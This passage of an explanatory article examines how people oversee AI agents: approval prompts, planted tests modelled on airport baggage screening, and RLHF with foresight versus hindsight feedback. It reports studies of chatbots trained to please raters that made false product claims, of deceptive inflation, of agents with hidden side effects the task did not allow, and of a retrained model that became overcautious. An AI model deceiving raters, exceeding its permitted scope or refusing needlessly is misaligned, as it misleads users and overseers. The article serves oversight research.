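| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
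| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

The draws corrected an exaggerated fear of ordinary losses. But the median estimate for the rarest loss, which had been almost right, fell to about half the true figure. Individual estimates of that loss were still closer to the truth on average, because fewer people were far off. Small samples probably explain part of the drop in the median, since about one person in five would see a loss of that size at most once in 30 draws.

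Bradbury and colleagues regard the extra risk-taking as an improvement. The students felt better informed and were no less satisfied with their choices after learning what they had earned, although they had only about $25 at stake. The same effect could be harmful for overseers. An investor who reads a description may be too afraid of losses, while an experienced user of a coding agent is more likely to be too relaxed. If that user practises on clean-ups that go wrong as rarely as real ones, they may check even less.

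### How often practice should go wrong

Practice at the true rate of harm also takes a long time. By the earlier formula for small samples, a user would need about 138 practice cases for a 50% chance of seeing a 1-in-200 harm at least once, which would take 69 minutes at 30 seconds per case. A 95% chance would require 598 cases, or about five hours. For a 1-in-2,000 harm, a 50% chance would take more than 11 hours.

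Practice therefore has to include more failures than real work does. Suppose a user judges 40 clean-ups, half of which destroy something the team needs. As in the earlier example of a selective warning, the command selects recently opened files in 80% of the harmful cases and about 5% of the harmless ones. The user will see this sign in 16 harmful cases and one harmless case, and may conclude that 94% of clean-ups with the sign are harmful. In real work, where one clean-up in 200 does harm, only 7% of those with the sign are harmful.

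The practice has taught the user something true, which is that the sign is about 16 times as common in harmful clean-ups as in harmless ones. It has taught them the wrong starting point. A stated base rate can correct this, because

odds of harm given the sign = odds of harm overall × 16

The overall odds are 1 to 199, which gives odds of about 0.08 to 1, or a probability of about 7%. In practice the overall odds were 1 to 1.

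The error matters most for clean-ups without the sign. In the practice set, 4 out of 23 of these (17%) did harm, so a user who relied on that figure at work would check every one. In reality, only 1 in 946 does harm. Leaving one unchecked therefore loses the user a little over a minute on average, so a two-minute check takes more time than it saves.

A designer could tell users, "Half of these practice cases go wrong. In real work, 5 in 1,000 do." But people may not use the stated rate, since experience often has more influence than stated odds. Bradbury and colleagues ran two versions in which the description came after the draws, and the description didn't shift choices consistently in either direction. Because the description and the draws agreed, this result is only weak evidence about whether a description can correct a false impression.

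It might work better to let users experience the true rate separately. After the 40 practice cases, the software could play through 1,000 simulated clean-ups in a couple of minutes and turn five of them red, similar to the accelerating display in the 2013 investment experiment. Users might have to draw some of the samples themselves. Bradbury and colleagues required manual draws because earlier research had found that active exploration can have quite different effects from watching. The simulation would also be only as good as its estimate of the true rate, and nobody knows that rate for most agent actions.

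The practice cases could come from real incidents, such as the accidental deletion of a user's home directory. Hertwig and Wulff say it is an open question how far seeing what happened to someone else works like personal experience. The effect may also fade. They mention a study of 1,300 settlements hit by major floods, where people were moving back towards the river by the second generation. Users would probably need to repeat the practice at much shorter intervals.

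The closest trial with AI agents seems to be *SWE-WhatIf* (2026). It takes a recorded session between a programmer and a coding agent and replays part of it with three different agents in a copy of the project, while a model simulates the programmer. Participants predicted which agent would do best on their own session, read the three replays side by side, and then ranked the agents again. Differences in how the agents asked questions, listened and explained affected which one people preferred. Such replays could help someone choose an agent before trusting it with real work. But the study measured which agents people preferred, so it doesn't show whether simulated experience would help people refuse a dangerous command. The replays also took 20 to 40 minutes to create, which is too long for an ordinary permission prompt.

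### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used threat image projection to give baggage screeners practice during real work. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item; otherwise, staff search the bag.

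In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who were better at finding the fake items were also better at finding the real ones. A score one standard deviation higher raised a screener's odds of passing a covert test by almost half. For a screener with the average success rate of 79%, that would mean a rise to about 85%.

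This is good evidence that planted tests measure something useful, but weaker evidence that they make people more alert, because all the screeners took them, leaving no comparison group. Scores rose over the four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the stored images. The system also didn't record false alarms in a usable form, so some high scorers may just have been more inclined to suspect any bag.

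For approval requests, a planted test could work like Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command, except that users would find out immediately whether they had caught it. The tests would take little time, since someone who answers 50 prompts a day would see only one or two fakes a day at the airport's rate of 2.9%. But Buser and colleagues found that it took 214 tests on average to reach a reliability of 0.8 (where 1 would mean no random error), the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person. That would take the same user about 150 working days, so planted tests are better suited to comparing prompt designs across many users than to grading one user.

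They could also train people to recognise only the tests. Some fake items in baggage X-rays look wrong. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, for instance, or sit at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), screeners judged that 34% of the images with fake items had either a visual flaw of this kind or an unrealistic scenario.

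In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers then measured how much the flaws help by having 83 professional screeners examine images from an airport with and without the fake items. Odd angles made items easier to find, but seeming to pass through other objects did not. Odd angles occurred in about one image in six, and the researchers estimated that without them the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so screeners mostly weren't relying on these flaws. But the experiment doesn't show whether looking for flaws makes people miss real threats. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected a smaller share of the real items than of the fake ones.

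Planted commands could also be too obvious. If every one tried to erase the whole disk, users might learn to catch those and still approve a less obvious deletion that included the contract. Designers could make the planted commands more realistic by adapting them from real accidents and keeping the agent's usual wording and file names.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake item. Likewise, a user who hesitates over a deletion might approve it after reading "This is not a test." At the airport, that message leads to a search of the bag. A permission prompt could similarly open the list of files.

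### Lucky outcomes

Seeing how an action turned out can also mislead people about whether it was a good idea, a tendency called outcome bias. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People thought better of the decision when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the patient had died, though the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

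An agent that deletes old files without checking for a backup will usually do no harm. If one such deletion in 200 does harm, a user who reviews the results will see 199 successes for every failure, and may conclude that the agent works carefully. Reversible execution and faithful simulations both have this weakness. A bad outcome may still reveal that the agent skipped a step the user had assumed it took. But when harm is rare, a single good outcome is very little evidence that the agent was careful.

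An agent's result can look good even when the agent has done harm elsewhere. *SINGED* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as removing confidential details from a document or unpacking an archive. In one set of 216 runs, the agents completed the task 214 times, but 37 of those runs also had a hidden effect that the task did not allow. Depending on the task, this was a network request, a file written outside the permitted area, or a look at an unrelated file. The tasks were built to study such effects, so the numbers don't measure how common they are in ordinary use. A user who checked only the finished document would have found nothing wrong, but a record of every file and connection, like CAPER's, could have exposed the problem.

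Practice and planted tests can avoid outcome bias if the feedback is about the decision rather than its outcome. Suppose a user approves a practice deletion without looking at the files, and nothing goes wrong. The software could show the user that the list included 46 recently opened files and that there was no backup, then run the same decision on 200 simulated folders to show how often it ends badly. The user would learn that the approval was a poor decision, even though it turned out well.

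## Collecting ratings for training before or after the outcome is known

Developers also use people's judgements of an agent's work to train models. A rater who scores a deletion command from its text is judging a description, while one who first sees which files the team later missed is judging from experience. Training on ratings made before the outcome is known can teach a model to sound reassuring instead of being careful. Collecting ratings afterwards reduces that problem but can teach a model to ignore rare disasters.

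### How ratings train a model

The usual method of training on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as a "default ingredient" in the training of many language models, and points out that the method assumes raters can recognise good performance.

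Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out. If two answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers get equal scores if raters choose each one half the time. If raters choose one of them 73% of the time, its score is about one point higher than the other's.

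According to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), developers supplement human comparisons with feedback from other AI models and with rewards for results that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A verified result is a kind of outcome, but it covers only what the program checks. For example, an agent could pass a test for free disk space even though it had deleted the team's contract.

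### Foresight and hindsight feedback

Foresight feedback is a rating that someone gives before the consequences are known, so it rests on their prediction of what will happen. Hindsight feedback is a rating that someone gives after seeing real or simulated consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define a value for each. In slightly simplified notation, these are

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

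Hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one where a colleague needs the contract and there is no backup, and z is the person's state of mind after dealing with the AI. EU(s, z) is the person's expected benefit if s is the true state, given what they will do next. Both formulas average this benefit over the possible states. The foresight value weights the states by the person's own beliefs, b(s | z), while the hindsight value weights them by P(s), which comes from a world model, a separate model that predicts what will happen.

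What the AI tells people affects z, so it can change what they do next. Both formulas allow for that, but in the foresight formula z also affects the probabilities, so an AI can raise the foresight value just by making people more optimistic.

Suppose cleaning out the shared folder saves the user an hour. With the earlier 1-in-200 risk, the expected loss is six minutes, so the clean-up is worth 54 minutes on average. Now suppose the agent also says, without checking, that nobody uses these files. A rater who believes this might put the risk at 1 in 2,000 and value the clean-up at 59.4 minutes, although it is still worth 54 minutes on average.

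If an agent really checked the files and left the ones in use alone, its clean-up would be worth almost 60 minutes, but the rater would read the same reassuring sentence and give the same score. Writing that sentence is easier than checking 1,312 files, and training on these scores rewards the agent for writing it whether or not it checked the files.

Hindsight feedback removes this incentive only if the agent's claims can't influence the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's instructions. The world model can still get the odds wrong, but the agent gains nothing by trying to make the simulation more optimistic.

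### Shopping with a chatbot

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised customers on products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. If the product met the requirement, the score was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product earned the maximum score of 1.

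The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. With foresight feedback and one common training method, Llama-2-7B earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the satisfaction rating was lower, at 0.41, but the purchases scored higher, at 0.18. In one example, the model trained on foresight feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

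Next, 200 people each received one of 10 shopping scenarios. In every scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on foresight feedback and ten used one trained on hindsight feedback. Both chatbots were based on Llama-3-8B. People asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. People rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

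| Measure | Trained on foresight feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. For the chatbot trained on foresight, immediate ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well the purchases turned out.

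These are large differences, but the models were small even by 2025 standards and are far behind current ones. Language models also supplied all the training feedback. To check whether this was realistic, the researchers had 30 people judge each of 10 other scenarios, and the simulated rater agreed with the majority every time. This is encouraging, but it would happen 5% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. The people in the main study were also spending imaginary money, on products whose faults were obvious once they learned about them.

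Raters who know the outcome can also miss harm. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot had information on two, priced at $950 and $770, but mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have had no reason to complain, since it met the requirement. In this form of training, the rater learned only about the product the customer chose, not about the better deal. A rater who sees what happened after an agent deleted some files may likewise never learn that moving them to another drive would have worked better.

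### Earlier and later evidence

An earlier paper by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed raters who observe only part of what an AI does. They proved that under certain conditions RLHF produces models that make their performance look better than it was (deceptive inflation) or take too much trouble to make a good impression (overjustification). For example, an agent might inflate its performance by hiding an error message from the user, or overjustify its work by wasting an hour documenting how careful it was. Liang and colleagues study a different limit on raters, who can't see consequences that haven't happened yet.

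In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems, although the model had not become better at the tasks. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original results are therefore weak evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead raters, although in theory it still gives them an incentive to do so.

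Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension to collect delayed ratings from real users. It prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when a related email arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of their trust in the answer in 40 cases, and lowered it in 32 of those.

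One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. An immediate rating misses this kind of mistake. But the statistical evidence is weak, because trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), and that result wouldn't survive a correction for testing five measures. Also, an email on the same subject as ChatGPT's advice doesn't prove that the person acted on it. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings, so the study shows only that people's opinions change.

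*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) provides a closer parallel to training on foresight, although no people were involved. The researchers trained a model to propose research ideas and rewarded it using another model's predictions of how well the ideas would work. The gap between predicted and real reward rose sharply late in training, to about 2.0, when the predictor was left unchanged, but stayed below 1 when the researchers repeatedly corrected it using real results. One correction, based on 236 real runs, reduced the gap from 0.85 to 0.17. A predictor that is accurate at the start can therefore become unreliable as the model it rewards changes. Human raters may have the same problem if they never learn how the actions they approved turned out.

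Developers can sometimes use real outcomes without waiting for them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict events that have already happened, but hides from it everything that became known after the prediction date. The reward depends on what happened. This works when there is a public record of the result, which is unlikely for a deleted contract.

### When a single outcome hides a rare loss

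Bad outcomes were common in the shopping study, so raters learned a lot from seeing one outcome. When harm is rare, a single outcome can be misleading, as in the following hypothetical example.

Suppose an agent can act in two ways. Option A always yields 3 points. Option B yields 4 points with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 40. The average for B is

0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × (−40) = 1.8

A is clearly better on average. But if raters see one outcome of each option and choose the option with the better outcome, they will choose B whenever it yields 4, which is 95% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will give B a score 2.9 points higher than A's, because the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05 is 2.9. Training will then push the agent towards B.

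The raters are right to prefer 4 to 3, and this result doesn't depend on them forgetting anything or misjudging the odds. The comparisons record which option won but not by how much, so the reward model would give B the same score if the rare loss were 4,000 points instead of 40.

In the shared-folder example, raters who compare one clean-up done with the two-minute check and one done without it will nearly always prefer the agent that skips the check, although skipping it loses time on average. Collecting more comparisons would only make the reward model more certain to score skipping higher.

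Foresight feedback can do better than hindsight feedback here. A rater who reads the true odds of both options and works out the averages will choose A, and one who overweights the 5% risk will choose it even more readily. An accurate description is more useful in this case than a single experience, although hindsight does protect against false descriptions.

The problem applies to Liang and colleagues' method. They define hindsight value as an average over possible outcomes, but their simulated raters chose between pairs of conversations. They also prove that hindsight ratings come closer to ideal ones as raters see further into the future. Seeing further would help with a contract that nobody needs until spring, but not with a loss that happens in only one of 200 possible futures.

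In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) developed a general theory of hidden context, which is any information that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. Here, the hidden context is which outcome occurred. They proved that the usual training method then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this result as a "central" lesson for training on preferences, because choosing a training method also means choosing a voting rule.

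The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, but a few need the grant badly. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant because the comparisons don't measure how much it matters to those few.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pairwise training ranks options correctly by their average value if chance affects every option in the same way and the variation isn't too unusual. The example with A and B breaks the first condition because only B carries a risk of rare disaster, and careful and careless agents probably differ in the same way.

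### Pairwise training and hazard probabilities

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that pairwise training can also make a model too cautious. The model predicted what would happen when a robot arm pushed a cube past an object it was supposed to avoid. It gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes, nine of which were hazards, such as dropping the cube. Before the pairwise training, its estimates of the total probability of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

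The researchers then trained the model on comparisons from a truthful judge. The judge knew how a push had turned out and picked the more accurate of two possible descriptions. After this training, the model assigned between 33% and 43% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in the given situation. In one case it put the chance of a hazard at 36.7%, when the true figure was 20%.

This happened because a description can win a comparison even if it is never true. Suppose the cube lands on its target and touches nothing. The judge will prefer "elsewhere on the table, no contact" to "off the table, with contact", even if neither ever happens in this layout. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference raises the probability of the first description.

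The distortion led to too many refusals. With a safety threshold that the researchers had chosen for the original model, the retrained model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, compared with 1.7% before, and never wrongly allowed one. Much of the harm came from four physically impossible outcomes, all counted as hazards. Without them, the model still misplaced about 29 percentage points of probability, but its decisions were less than one point worse on average.

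So the error was in the opposite direction from the one in the example with A and B, where a reward model scores actions but doesn't capture how large a rare loss is. In the robot study, a model predicts outcomes and treats similarity to the truth as probability. Both models learn how often something wins, which is not what the developer needs to know. Shi and colleagues used one small model and one simulated task, and they didn't test whether their kind of training can also make hazards seem too unlikely.

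The model learned from the same comparisons and stayed accurate when the researchers used a formula that accounted for how the judge made its choices, so the comparisons did contain the right information. But nobody knows as exactly how human raters make their choices.

### Keeping rare losses in the ratings

One remedy is to show raters several outcomes of each option. In the example, suppose raters see the same number of outcomes for A and B and choose the option with the higher average. If that number is 44 or less, they choose B only when none of B's outcomes is a loss.

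| Outcomes of each option | Comparisons that B wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 40 | 13% |

Raters would need to see 14 outcomes before most of them preferred A. For a harm that happens once in 200 clean-ups, they would need about 139. With fewer, most raters would never see the harm, which is the same sampling error that affects people who learn from experience. Nobody will read 139 simulated clean-ups to give one rating. The software could summarise them, but then the rater is reading a description again and may give the rare loss too much weight.

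Another remedy is to ask raters to score how good or bad each outcome was instead of choosing the better one. If the scores are 3, 4 and −40, a reward model that predicts the average score will learn 3 for A and 1.8 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this method, called least-squares regression, recovers the true average even when the hidden context isn't among the reward model's inputs. They also prove that no method can always do so from comparisons alone, however many there are.

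The rating scale has to reflect how large the worst losses are. Suppose raters use a five-point scale and give 5 to an outcome of 4, 4 to an outcome of 3, and 1 to a loss of 40. Option B then averages 4.8 and option A averages 4, so the reward model again scores B higher. Rating outcomes in minutes or dollars lost would avoid this. Such ratings are easier to give for a lost contract than for an embarrassing email, where people may disagree widely about how much harm it did.

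Even with a good scale, rare losses make averages unreliable. The results for B vary so much that it would take about 255 of them to estimate its average to within 0.6 points, half of the difference between A and B, as measured by the standard error. Developers can save effort by simulating more failures than would normally occur and then correcting for it. If half of the simulated outcomes for B are losses, each loss should get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each success a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted average is

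0.5 × 0.1 × (−40) + 0.5 × 1.9 × 4 = 1.8

Without the weights it would be −18, and the agent would learn to avoid B even if the loss were rare enough to accept. As with practice on simulated incidents, the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the true rate.

This remedy works only if raters also score magnitude. If they still pick the better of two, the same weights bring B's share of wins back to 95%.

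*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating how often a rare failure happens. The method starts many responses and regularly shifts effort towards those that signals inside the model suggest are heading for a failure. It estimated the probability of rare unsafe responses more efficiently than ordinary sampling. It could estimate how often an agent writes a dangerous command, but not how often a folder contains a file that someone will need, because that depends on the team.

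Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a different precaution for developers who have only comparisons. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, which tends to be wide where raters' choices conflict. Developers can then train the agent to do well at the low end of the range. In a test on answers to prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of the range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The comparisons still don't provide enough information to determine whether a rare defeat loses one point or 40.

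Raters could also judge the agent's decision instead of its result. This limits outcome bias, but raters would again have to trust a description of what the agent did.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

All of these remedies assume that raters have fairly stable opinions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by asking 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and many gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

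This suggests that people often don't remember what they preferred or why, which matters if a developer asks them to revise a rating after the outcome is known. The browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built should help, because it displays the original question and answer again. The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, since people's original choices may have been sensible and ordinary rating systems don't swap answers.

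Developers may also fail to notice bad ratings. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the choices in a set of training data, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversals did much more damage in pairs whose answers were close in quality. Two commands that look equally harmless in a permission prompt would be such a pair, even if one is far more dangerous.

### Language models as raters

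Developers increasingly use language models as raters, partly because they are cheaper than people, but the models' judgments can be unstable too. Wu also told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, some objected far less, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu pressured models to change a correctly reported choice, a typical model changed it 91% of the time.

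Language models may also treat described and experienced risks differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, showing them either the written odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The whole list stayed in view, so the models didn't have to remember the outcomes.

Leading models trained to reason through mathematical problems, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like someone who always maximises expected value, and reading a list of outcomes changed their choices only modestly. Ordinary conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, were less consistent, and their choices changed a lot. The choices of most smaller, openly available reasoning models also changed a lot.

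It isn't clear that the gap in conversational models is the same as the one in people. When Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the models' choices from lists of outcomes, three of the four leading conversational models seemed to overweight small probabilities, whereas people who learn from experience usually underweight them. Sampling error may also explain part of the gap, because a short list may not match the true odds. In the paper's example, a gamble with a 70% chance of $100 becomes a list in which $100 appears 15 times out of 20. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

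*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared how people and two inexpensive models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, learn from feedback. The models and 110 people made 100 choices each and saw the results of both options every time. In one task, they could take 0 for certain or a gamble that paid 1 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10, a slight loss on average. People took the gamble 71% of the time, and the models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers presented past results. When the rare outcome was a large gain, both people and models mostly avoided the gamble, even though it was better on average.

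The models therefore seemed to underweight rare events as people do, but for a different reason. They mostly reacted to the latest result. In the first task, 81% to 98% of their choices matched whichever option had just paid more, compared with 67% for people. After a loss of 10, they avoided the gamble once and then went back to it. They showed no sign of wavy recency, in which people's response to a rare event weakens and later strengthens.

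Neither study asked models to rate an agent's actions, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to training. If a model rater reacted mainly to the latest result, its rating of a careless agent would depend on whether the one harmful clean-up came last in the list. A developer could test for this by shuffling the list and checking whether the rating changes. Having an ordinary program calculate the average loss from the simulated outcomes and give the rater that figure would be safer still. The leading reasoning models would probably use the figure well, since they chose almost exactly by expected value when given the odds in writing.
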